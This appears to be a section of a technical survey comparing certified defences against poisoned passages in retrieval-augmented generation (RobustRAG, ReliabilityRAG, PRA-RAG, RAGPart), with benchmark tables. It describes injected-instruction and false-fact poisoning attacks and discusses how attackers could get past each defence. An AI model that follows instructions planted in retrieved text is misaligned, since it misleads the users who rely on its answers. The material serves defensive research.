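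### Accuracy with and without an attack

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all weak by the standards of 2026. They used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, and 100 from Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google. For long answers, the models wrote 50 short biographies, which GPT-3.5 graded for factual accuracy. Google Search supplied ten passages for each question.

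In the revised version, Mistral with keywords answered 71% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified against one inserted passage. The first version reported 59% and 45%. A lower threshold would raise the first figure and lower the second because more words are kept, but an appendix to the revision gives the same certified 38% for α = 0.3, so it is unclear which setting produced the 38%.

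The first version compared the methods across all three models. Each cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the certified score where there is one:

| Model | Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No retrieval | 8 | 30 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 69 / 0 | 61 / 0 | 78.4 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Keywords | 59 / 45 | 54 / 47 | 64.8 / 46.6 |
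| Mistral-7B | Decoding | 58 / 41 | 62 / 34 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | No retrieval | 2 | 10 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary RAG | 61 / 0 | 57 / 0 | 71.8 / 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Keywords | 57 / 49 | 58 / 51 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Decoding | 51 / 24 | 49 / 27 | 62.4 / 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | No retrieval | 2 | 24.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary RAG | 65.4 / 0 | 58.8 / 0 | 76.6 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Keywords | 56.4 / 37.8 | 54.2 / 37.0 | 59.4 / 24.0 |

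The biography rows for decoding use η = 0.4, which Xiang and colleagues chose for robustness. With η = 0.1, Mistral scored 71.2 without an attack and had an approximate certified score of 45.6.

On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, voting reduced accuracy only slightly. Ordinary RAG answered 80% to 82% of the questions correctly, while voting answered 76% to 81% correctly and certified 69% to 71%. When the answers are free text, voting reduces accuracy more and certifies fewer questions.

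With 100 questions, a certified accuracy of 38% has a margin of error of about ten points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

A model that reads no passages can't be misled by poisoned ones, so its ordinary score is also its certified score. On RealtimeQA, that score is so low that RobustRAG's certified score is a large improvement. For biographies, however, Mistral scored 59.4 without retrieval, and the best certified score with retrieval was 51.2, so an operator who cared only about the worst case would do better without retrieval. In the revised version, Mistral's certified accuracy on Natural Questions was 26% with keywords and 29% with decoding, both below the 30% it reached without retrieval.

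The certificates for GPT-3.5 are weaker than those for the other two models because the proofs require a model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Xiang and colleagues ensured this for the other two by always choosing the most probable token, but GPT-3.5 didn't offer a deterministic mode, so they averaged five runs.

The meaning of a valid certificate depends on how the test scores answers. An answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so "Everest, though some sources say Fuji" would pass. A certified biography score limits the average damage, but a biography with one seriously false sentence could still get a decent score. GPT-3.5 assigns the biography scores, and it can make mistakes.

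### Tests against actual attacks

Xiang and colleagues also inserted real malicious passages. One kind instructed the model to give a particular wrong answer, and the other contained false facts written by GPT-4 as in *PoisonedRAG*. They repeated the text ten times within the passage to make the attack stronger. On RealtimeQA, the first version reported these results:

| Model | System | Accuracy, injected instruction | Attack success | Accuracy, false facts | Attack success |
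|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 5% | 66% | 16% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | Keywords | 58% | 7% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary RAG | 1% | 97% | 9% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B | Keywords | 54% | 7% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary RAG | 10.2% | 82.2% | 51.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Keywords | 52.6% | 5.0% | 51.6% | 4.6% |

Attack success is the share of answers that contain the attacker's text. A single poisoned passage took over ordinary RAG in most cases, and RobustRAG largely prevented this. For Mistral, keyword accuracy under attack stayed within two points of keyword accuracy without an attack, well above the certified 45%. Under the worst possible attack, it would fall somewhere between 45% and the accuracy measured under attack.

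GPT-3.5 resisted false facts much better than the other models. RobustRAG did not change GPT-3.5's accuracy but made the attacker's answer appear far less often. The defence did worst with Llama and decoding on Natural Questions, where an injected instruction still succeeded 26% of the time.

In the biography test, the injected instruction made ordinary RAG with Mistral include the attacker's sentence every time, while the sentence never appeared with RobustRAG. But RobustRAG lowered the biography scores even without an attack, by 1 to 17 points depending on the model and method. *ReliabilityRAG*, a later defence, also lists long-form generation as a weak point of earlier robust methods.

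### More corrupted passages

Certified accuracy falls steadily with each additional bad passage. These are the first version's figures for Mistral with ten passages, with α = 0.5 and β = 5 for keywords. Each cell gives the certified accuracy against inserted passages, followed by the figure for rewritten ones:

| Corrupted passages | Multiple choice, vote | RealtimeQA, keywords | RealtimeQA, decoding | Natural Questions, keywords |
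|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 / 67 | 44 / 40 | 41 / 28 | 46 / 43 |
| 2 | 60 / 51 | 38 / 32 | 27 / 17 | 40 / 30 |
| 3 | 53 / 41 | 34 / 28 | 20 / 6 | 27 / 21 |

Keyword aggregation holds up better than decoding aggregation, whose certificate fails if the top token's lead is too small at any step. COPA's certificates for whole episodes have the same weakness, since they are only as strong as their weakest step. Raising the keyword thresholds improves protection but removes more genuine words, and could lower Mistral's accuracy without an attack from 59% to 52%.

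When five of the ten passages are corrupt, nothing can be certified. Xiang and colleagues consider this natural, because a person couldn't tell which half to believe either. But *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each question, and if all five reach the top ten, no certificate of this kind can cover the attack.

Accuracy and certified accuracy both rose as Xiang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 2 to 20, though the gains were smaller beyond 10 because later passages seldom add anything new. Retrieving more passages also makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt half of them, but only if the attacker can't fill the additional places as well.

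Larger groups have the opposite effect. With ω = 2, ten passages give at most five answers, so α = 0.2 sets the keyword threshold at 1 or lower. The words from one corrupted group could then always reach the final prompt. Larger groups therefore require a higher α or more passages.

### Time and computation

RobustRAG adds computation to every question, whereas the methods for classifiers, clients and recommenders require extra training. With ten passages, keyword aggregation runs the model eleven times instead of once. Decoding aggregation processes each passage separately for every token it generates. In the revised version of the paper, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. The increase is smaller than the number of model runs suggests because the isolated prompts are short and can run in parallel.

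Secure decoding is also impractical with a model accessed through a commercial API. For GPT-3.5, each request returned the probabilities for only one token, and the next request had to process the whole prompt again. Xiang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3.5 only with voting and keywords.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, criticize RobustRAG as slow and computationally demanding because it needs several model calls per question. *RbFT* (2025), which instead fine-tunes the model to cope with bad passages, also objects to the computation required, and argues that methods like RobustRAG tend to fail when much of the retrieved text is bad, because the model still depends on that text. RobustRAG's certificate doesn't cover that case, but an operator has to expect it.

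Computing the certificates takes longer than answering. For short questions, a full test with one setting took under half an hour, including certification. For the biographies, certification took as long as 10 to 24 hours because there are so many possible texts.

### Certifying needs clean passages and the right answer

To compute τ, the defender needs the correct answer and passages known to be clean. Xiang and colleagues assumed that Google Search results were clean, though some were irrelevant, and used GPT-4 to add alternative wordings to the reference answers. An operator answering a new question has neither, so certified accuracy describes how robust the system would be on questions like those in the test set, not whether a particular answer is safe.

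However, as with classifiers, the certificate can also be computed from passages that may already be poisoned. Suppose the operator has ten passages, one of which may be malicious. If one is, the clean set would have contained the other nine and one passage that the attack pushed out. Replacing any one of the ten with arbitrary text covers this case, and RobustRAG's certificate for rewritten passages accounts for every such replacement. When each answer comes from a single passage, the operator could therefore list every answer that the clean passages might have produced. If they all name the same mountain, the attack did not change the answer, and the operator can know this without a reference answer. The published certification procedure works only from clean passages.

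As in the earlier settings, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in a component that all the votes share, which here is the language model.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolation fails if only one passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues describe a question about an organization whose unclassified websites had suffered a cyberattack. One of the five passages named NATO, the correct answer. From the other four, the model answered "Several hundred US companies and organizations", "U.S. government", "SolarWinds" and "I don't know". No word appeared in two answers, so the method kept none of them, and the model guessed NASA. Ordinary RAG answered correctly because the model could compare all five passages in one prompt.

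No choice of threshold helps when one genuine passage supports the right answer and the attacker can insert a passage that supports another, because a method that treats all passages alike has no basis for choosing between them. Certifying an answer against one inserted passage requires at least two genuine passages that support it, or some other reason to trust one passage more than another.

Other questions can be answered only by combining passages. To state the population of a novelist's birthplace, for example, the model may need one passage that names the town and another that gives its population. Given either passage alone, it should reply "I don't know".

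Xiang and colleagues limited RobustRAG to questions that one passage can answer, arguing that longer ones can be broken into single steps, but they left open how to do that. Later steps would also depend on earlier answers, so identifying the wrong town would lead to the wrong population. If each step had a 38% chance of being certified, and these chances were independent, only about 14% of two-step questions would be certified from end to end.

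Putting several passages into each prompt helps only if the passages needed for the answer are in the same prompt. If ten passages are split into five pairs and the two needed passages are equally likely to be at any rank, the chance that they share a pair is one in nine. With two groups of five, the chance rises to four in nine, but one bad passage then corrupts one of the two answers.

Overlapping groups of passages could help with questions that require facts from more than one document. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws random subsets of three from eight retrieved passages, and its test sets include HotpotQA, which has questions of this kind. Any two passages appear together in six of the 56 possible subsets. But each passage appears in 21, so a single poisoned one can affect more than a third of the subsets.

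## Retrieval defences that use rank, sampling or embeddings, and the attacks that test them (2025–2026)

RobustRAG gives every retrieved passage an equal vote, and it protects an answer only if few passages are corrupted. But a search engine's first result usually deserves more trust than its tenth, and voting on separate answers discards much of the passages' content. Defences published since 2025 try to fix both problems. ReliabilityRAG uses rank, PRA-RAG compares and averages embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), and other methods try to keep poisoned documents out of the search results.

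### Finding the largest group of passages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a method of the same name, which works as follows with ten retrieved passages:

1. Have the language model answer the question from each passage alone, and drop the passages that lead to "I don't know".
2. Compare every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another.
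3. Find the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other.
4. If several sets are equally large, compare their rank numbers in order and take the set that comes first. For example, passages 1, 3 and 6 beat passages 2, 4 and 5.
5. Put the passages in the chosen set into one prompt and generate the final answer.

Step 3 finds a maximum independent set in a graph. This is a classic hard problem, but with 20 or fewer passages a computer can check every subset, about a million at most, in milliseconds.

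Step 5 is the main difference from RobustRAG, whose final prompt contains only keywords. It lets the model read and combine whole passages, which helps most with long answers. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained an injected instruction. Each cell shows the scores without an attack, with the malicious passage at rank 1, and with it at rank 10.

| Test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
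|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 77 / 49 / 64 | 71 / 68 / 70 | 76 / 70 / 76 |
| Natural Questions | 66.6 / 31.2 / 41 | 60.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 | 66 / 59.6 / 65.4 |
| Biographies | 81 / 65.6 / 9.8 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy, whereas RobustRAG loses about 20 points on biographies. However, a malicious passage that gets into ReliabilityRAG's chosen set can influence the model as freely as in ordinary RAG, while under RobustRAG it could only contribute words.

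### What the selection rule guarantees

Suppose the NLI model never makes a mistake, so genuine answers never contradict each other and a malicious answer contradicts every genuine one. The genuine passages then form a consistent set, and any consistent set that includes a malicious passage contains no genuine ones. If fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the genuine passages are therefore the largest consistent set, and choosing that set is equivalent to a majority vote that doesn't use rank.

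With an imperfect NLI model, *ReliabilityRAG* proves a weaker result. It assumes that at most a fifth of the k passages are malicious. With m genuine passages, a constant μ below 1/2 and a small constant δ, the error rates must satisfy

- false contradictions between genuine answers < μ/m
- missed contradictions between a genuine and a malicious answer < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m)

where e is about 2.718. The chance that a malicious passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

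For ten passages, two of them malicious, and μ = 1/4, the limits are about 3% and 23%. The NLI model misjudges about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately hard ones. The comparison is rough because those tests have three possible labels instead of two, but the conditions probably don't hold. Even if they did, the theorem would guarantee little for ten passages. The proof bounds the probability of two kinds of failure, and the bound for the first alone is at least 56% with ten passages and 28% with twenty.

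*ReliabilityRAG* therefore also relies on simulations. With 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed contradictions, malicious passages almost never entered the chosen set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

Both the theorem and the simulations assume that the NLI model's errors are independent. This is a serious weakness because genuine answers to a factual question are nearly identical, so a malicious answer that the NLI model fails to flag against one of them will probably pass against all of them. *ReliabilityRAG* tested such an attack, in which the malicious passage makes the language model give the right and the wrong answer as alternatives. With the malicious passage at rank 1 of 50, the attack raised the share of questions where that passage reached the final prompt from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the language model usually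 chose the right alternative when it also saw genuine passages.

The paper does not test a harder attack, in which a passage looks harmless alone and misleads the model only when other passages are present. The selection step can't detect this because it evaluates each passage by the answer the model gives from that passage alone. RobustRAG's keyword method is less exposed because it puts each passage in a separate prompt unless the operator chooses to group them.

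Another experiment suggests that contradiction checking is only part of the reason the defence works. *ReliabilityRAG* reversed each of the NLI model's verdicts with a probability of one half, making them random. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, accuracy under attack was still 51% to 55%, compared with 65% to 67% when only a tenth of the verdicts were reversed. Ordinary RAG scored 12% with the malicious passage at rank 10. Much of the protection may come from using fewer passages.

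### If the attacker also controls rank

For longer lists, *ReliabilityRAG* adds sampling. In its tests with 50 passages, it draws 20 samples of two passages each, answers the question from each sample, and applies the selection rule to the samples. Each rank has 0.9 times the weight of the rank above it, so samples mostly contain highly ranked passages.

These weights make the defence much stronger against attackers at the bottom of the list and much weaker against attackers at the top. The following table shows the expected share of samples that contain at least one malicious passage:

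| Malicious passages among 50 | All at the top | All at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 7% |

An attacker can affect most of the samples with four passages at the top ranks but would need 39 at the lowest. With equal weights, the attacker would need 15 passages at any rank.

Under the sampling theorem, if the selection rule works whenever the share of samples containing malicious passages is below a certain limit, enough samples will make the whole method work with high probability. *ReliabilityRAG* gives an example in which malicious passages have a tenth of the total weight, about as much as the top passage, and calculates that 20 samples give a 97.86% chance of a robust answer. This assumes that the selection rule can tolerate malicious passages in almost half of the samples, which the paper proves only for a perfect NLI model. With the one-fifth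 limit from the other theorem, the same calculation requires about 19,000 samples.

In tests with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a malicious passage reached the final prompt for 61.4% of questions when it was at rank 1, 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. The rate at rank 1 is probably high partly because many of the other passages don't answer the question, and when they drop out, the top passage makes up more of what remains. When the malicious passage was at rank 1, the attacker's answer also appeared more often than it did under RobustRAG.

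The argument for trusting rank is that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, so getting a page to the top is hard. This is plausible for popular queries on the open web. However, the experiments re-sorted Google's result snippets with a model that scores how relevant each text is to the question, rather than using Google's ranking. An attacker can write a relevant passage without having a trustworthy website, so an operator who re-ranks this way loses much of the protection. The experiments also placed the malicious passages at chosen ranks and didn't measure how hard it would be to reach those ranks.

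Besides rank, *ReliabilityRAG* suggests using citation counts as a signal for academic papers, and the author's seniority and the date of the last update for company documents. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, which includes the source's authority in the retrieval score.

### PRA-RAG: averaging passages instead of answers

ReliabilityRAG runs the language model once for each passage or sample. *PRA-RAG* avoids this by comparing embeddings and running the model only once. With eight retrieved passages and subsets of three, it works as follows:

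1. Form all 56 possible subsets of three passages.
2. Compute an embedding of each passage, and join the three embeddings in each subset into one long vector, in order of rank.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of these vectors.
4. For each subset, find the smallest angle within which more than half of all the subsets lie. Choose the subset with the smallest such angle.
5. Average the embeddings of its three passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and pass the result to the language model.

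The chosen subset lies at the centre of the tightest majority. One poisoned passage appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, so the other 35 still form a majority.

The guarantee limits how far an attack can move this centre. Let F(X) be the centre for the clean passages X, and F(X′) the centre after the attacker has changed at most ε of them. Let R be a radius such that, after any such attack, more than half of the vectors still lie within angle R of F(X). Then

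angle between F(X) and F(X′) ≤ 2R

For the proof, consider the vectors after the attack. More than half lie within R of F(X). More than half also lie within R of F(X′), because the smallest radius around F(X′) that contains a majority is at most R. Two majorities must share at least one vector. That vector is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

Finding the exact centre is slow, so *PRA-RAG* chooses the centre from among the vectors, which loosens the bound to 3R. To compute R for one corrupted passage, it sorts the distances from the centre and takes the 50th smallest. If the attacker changes 21 of those 50 vectors, 29 are unchanged, which is still a majority of 56.

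The theorem requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. With eight passages, this holds if one is poisoned but not if two are, because only 20 of the 56 subsets of three are then clean. The paper also gives bounds for four poisoned passages among twenty, but the theorem doesn't apply because only 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are clean.

For long lists, *PRA-RAG* uses a random sample of 200 subsets. It proves that, with high probability and if the majority is wide enough, the radius computed from the sample is no larger than the true one. A safety guarantee needs the opposite bound, because a radius that is too small makes the claimed limit on the attack too low. The paper says it can't prove that bound without further assumptions. In its tests, sampling usually changed the result by less than 3%.

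### A bound on an embedding does not protect the answer

The PRA-RAG theorem does not cover the language model's answer. Extending it from the embedding to the answer would require knowing how far the model's input can move before the answer changes, and *PRA-RAG* neither proves nor measures this. Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning has the same problem.

The bounds are also very loose. For the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, the average bound was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B. Two vectors at 90 degrees have nothing in common, so a limit of 100 degrees allows the attacked result to be completely unrelated to the clean one.

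A tight bound wouldn't be enough either, because texts can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) compares a correct document about Mount Everest's location with a semantically similar one that places it in Spain. A poisoned passage like the second could move the average very little and still change the answer.

To connect the bound to the choice of clean passages, an appendix to *PRA-RAG* assumes that most clean subsets lie close together and that every subset with a poisoned passage lies farther away. Elsewhere, the paper says it doesn't assume strict separation. An attacker who imitates genuine passages can break the appendix's assumption. Even if it holds, an attack could lead PRA-RAG to choose a different clean subset, which may not contain the answer.

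The theorem also covers the long vector for the chosen subset, but the model receives a weighted average of that subset's three embeddings. For models such as GPT-5-mini, which the researchers could use only through an API, a second language model first turns the average back into text, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

### PRA-RAG in tests

*PRA-RAG* tested several attacks on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries. Contriever, a widely used open retriever, supplied the passages. The paper describes its main setting as 20% poisoned, but 20% of eight passages rounds down to one, which is 12.5%. The table gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under PoisonedRAG, and the attack's success rate, all in per cent.

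| Model | Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 61 / 26 / 46 | 58 / 33 / 18 | 55 / 17 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 67 / 66 / 9 | 61 / 66 / 12 | 57 / 56 / 24 |
| Mistral-7B | PRA-RAG | 60 / 62 / 1 | 57 / 63 / 1 | 49 / 37 / 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67 / 31 / 45 | 73 / 35 / 33 | 55 / 23 / 43 |
| Vicuna-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 48 / 40 / 8 | 59 / 40 / 7 | 44 / 31 / 10 |
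| Vicuna-7B | PRA-RAG | 53 / 49 / 1 | 63 / 68 / 1 | 50 / 49 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | PRA-RAG | 64 / 53 / 6 | 68 / 69 / 0 | 45 / 49 / 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | PRA-RAG | 51 / 55 / 4 | 58 / 59 / 0 | 49 / 43 / 9 |

PRA-RAG was the best at keeping out the attacker's answer. The paper also claims the best overall accuracy, but with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate on all three datasets, both with and without an attack. On HotpotQA, the attack cut PRA-RAG's accuracy from 49% to 37%, although the attacker's answer appeared only 3% of the time. The poisoned passage apparently led to wrong answers other than the attacker's.

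With eight passages, PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question and RobustRAG about 27, but the difference depends heavily on the implementation. *ReliabilityRAG*, which ran its isolated answers in batches, took 0.61 seconds with ten passages, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. PRA-RAG slows down quickly as the number of passages grows, because the number of subsets rises. With Mistral-7B and 16 passages, it took 68 seconds on Natural Questions, or 11 with sampling.

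### Splitting documents before retrieval

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG needs many runs of a large model and several relevant passages, each of which can answer the question alone. Their defence, RAGPart, moves the partition into the retriever. It cuts each document into five fragments, computes an embedding of each, and averages the embeddings of every possible group of three, which gives ten averaged embeddings per document. The retriever makes ten separate lists of the best documents and selects the documents that appear most often.

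RAGPart defends against attackers who add text to an irrelevant document so that the retriever picks it. If the added text sits in one or two fragments, averaging dilutes it.

The vote resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, but Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee doesn't carry over because a classifier's vote has one winner, while a retriever returns several documents. A poisoned document can therefore get into the list without beating the best one. Returning a single document would restore the guarantee, but one is often not enough to answer the question.

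They do derive a condition under which the vote removes a single poisoned document, assuming that an averaged embedding is harmful only if at least two of its fragments are poisoned. If two of a document's five fragments are poisoned, only 3 of the 10 possible groups of three fragments contain both, so the vote removes the document. If three are poisoned, 7 of the 10 groups contain at least two, and the condition fails. The argument supports the design but is not a certificate, because nothing guarantees that one poisoned fragment is harmless.

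The partition also protects less here than in the other settings. One corrupted training example affects only one part of the training data, but an attacker may have written all five fragments of a document.

RAGMask, the second method in the paper, has no proof. It retrieves extra documents, hides a few words at a time, and checks whether the document becomes much less similar to the question. Words that cause a large drop when hidden are suspicious, so RAGMask deletes them and ranks the documents again.

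In tests on Natural Questions, both methods stopped most attacks but also lost many relevant documents. The table shows how often each retriever found at least one relevant document without an attack, and how often it returned at least one poisoned document under the paper's strongest attack, in which a language model rewrites a malicious document to match the question.

| Retriever | Relevant document found: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Poisoned document returned: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
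|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

RAGPart's retrieval of relevant documents fell by between 18 and 37 percentage points, a loss that Pathmanathan and colleagues call minimal. Using more, smaller fragments increased the loss. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the share of questions with a relevant document fell from 74% to 60% with five fragments and to 26% with twenty.

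Neither method can stop a false document that is relevant to the question without any added text, such as the one that places Everest in Spain. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a retriever can't catch this because it measures what a text is about, not whether it is true. The language model would have to compare the document with others, which leads back to voting on answers.

### Attackers who fill the top results

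No vote can help if most of the passages that answer the question come from the attacker, which can happen even when most of the list is genuine. *ReliabilityRAG* found that the correct answer appeared word for word in an average of 26% of retrieved passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages in a list of ten. Others may give the answer in different words, but three or four poisoned passages that agree could often match the number of genuine ones that answer the question.

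The experiments with many malicious passages avoid this problem. *ReliabilityRAG* replaced passages that lacked the answer with reworded copies of passages that contained it, so that every genuine passage supported the right answer. It then put all the malicious passages at the bottom. With four malicious passages among ten, Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52%, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. With 50 passages, of which the attacker controlled up to 20, accuracy fell gradually because, by the earlier calculation, twenty passages at the bottom reach only about 7% of the samples.

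One poisoned document is sometimes enough. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested an attack with one poisoned document per question against an isolate-then-aggregate defence modelled on RobustRAG. When the retriever returned the document, the attack succeeded for 43% of targets on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG, an older single-document attack, succeeded for 48%, 34% and 29%. The defence reduced the new attack's success on every dataset, but the paper didn't measure how much the defence itself lowers accuracy.

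These results don't contradict RobustRAG's theorem, which covers only the questions RobustRAG can certify. Some attacks may also have succeeded because RobustRAG uses a low keyword threshold when few passages yield an answer. HotpotQA is especially exposed because a single passage often can't answer its questions.

Kim and colleagues report attack success rates of 73%, 79% and 80% against RobustRAG, and 41%, 38% and 45% against Discern-and-Answer. They developed a competing defence, RAGDefender, so their comparison isn't independent. Even so, the difference from the 7% to 24% in the PRA-RAG tests, where one passage in eight was poisoned, shows how much the measured protection depends on the set-up.

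*SilentRetrieval* (2026) mentions a broader benchmark, RSB, which runs 13 attacks against 7 defences. In RSB, attacks were less effective when the corpus was larger, presumably because more genuine documents compete for the same places in the retrieved list.

### The defenders' replies

The usual reply is that filling the retrieved list with malicious passages takes too much effort. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) calls attacks that need a majority impractical because the attacker has to insert and maintain many passages. *PRA-RAG* makes the same argument and adds, as Xiang and colleagues did, that even a person would struggle to find the right answer in such a list.

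How convincing this is depends on the corpus. Placing several pages among the top results for a popular search is hard, but it may be easy in a collection that anyone can edit, since PoisonedRAG needed only five texts for each question. Obscure questions are also easier to attack, because few genuine pages compete with the attacker's. People would be confused too, but they can look up who published a page, whereas RobustRAG and PRA-RAG ignore the source.

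*Through the Stealth Lens* explicitly assumes that the clean passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two support it. In the TriviaQA results, on average fewer than two of the ten passages in a list contained the answer word for word, so even the second condition would often fail.

Genuine sources can also disagree when a question has several valid answers. *ReliabilityRAG* acknowledges that its rule would then tend to favour the view of the highest-ranked passages, and suggests that a future version could present each view or ask the user what they meant.

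### How the defences compare

The accuracy figures below are for Natural Questions without an attack, with the undefended system's figure in brackets. The figures for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG use GPT-4o-mini, and those for PRA-RAG use Mistral-7B. For RAGPart and RAGMask, the figures show how often the Multilingual E5 retriever found a relevant document.

| Defence | Unit of corruption | What the proof covers | Largest corrupted share in tests | Result without an attack | Extra language-model calls |
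|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | Retrieved passage | Quality of the answer, question by question | 40% | 60% (67%) | 10 for 10 passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Retrieved passage | Chance that only genuine passages reach the prompt, given limits on NLI errors | 40%, all at the lowest ranks | 66% (67%) | 10 for 10 passages |
| ReliabilityRAG with sampling | Retrieved passage, weighted by rank | The same, given enough samples | 40%, all at the lowest ranks | 69% (65%) | 20 for 50 passages |
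| PRA-RAG | Retrieved passage | Angle between embeddings | 20%, beyond the theorem's limit | 60% (61%) | None for open models |
| RAGPart | Fragment of a document | Removal of a poisoned document, under assumptions about fragments | Not given as a share of the list | 76% (94%) | None |
| RAGMask | Words in a document | Nothing | Not given as a share of the list | 80% (94%) | None |

RobustRAG is the only one of these that certifies the answer itself. It loses more accuracy than ReliabilityRAG, but whether it loses more than PRA-RAG depends on the model. In the PRA-RAG tests without an attack, RobustRAG was more accurate than PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B and less accurate with Vicuna-7B. In ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG, the model reads whole passages or their average, and the proofs cover only the steps before the final answer.

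All of these results come from benchmark questions. *ReliabilityRAG* is aimed at products such as Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search, but its tests used 50 to 500 questions per dataset, and its RealtimeQA questions date from 2023 or earlier. It warns that live commercial search could raise problems that these datasets don't show. For example, a real attacker can query the system repeatedly and adjust the passages until one works, whereas the malicious passages in most of these tests were written without knowledge of the defence.
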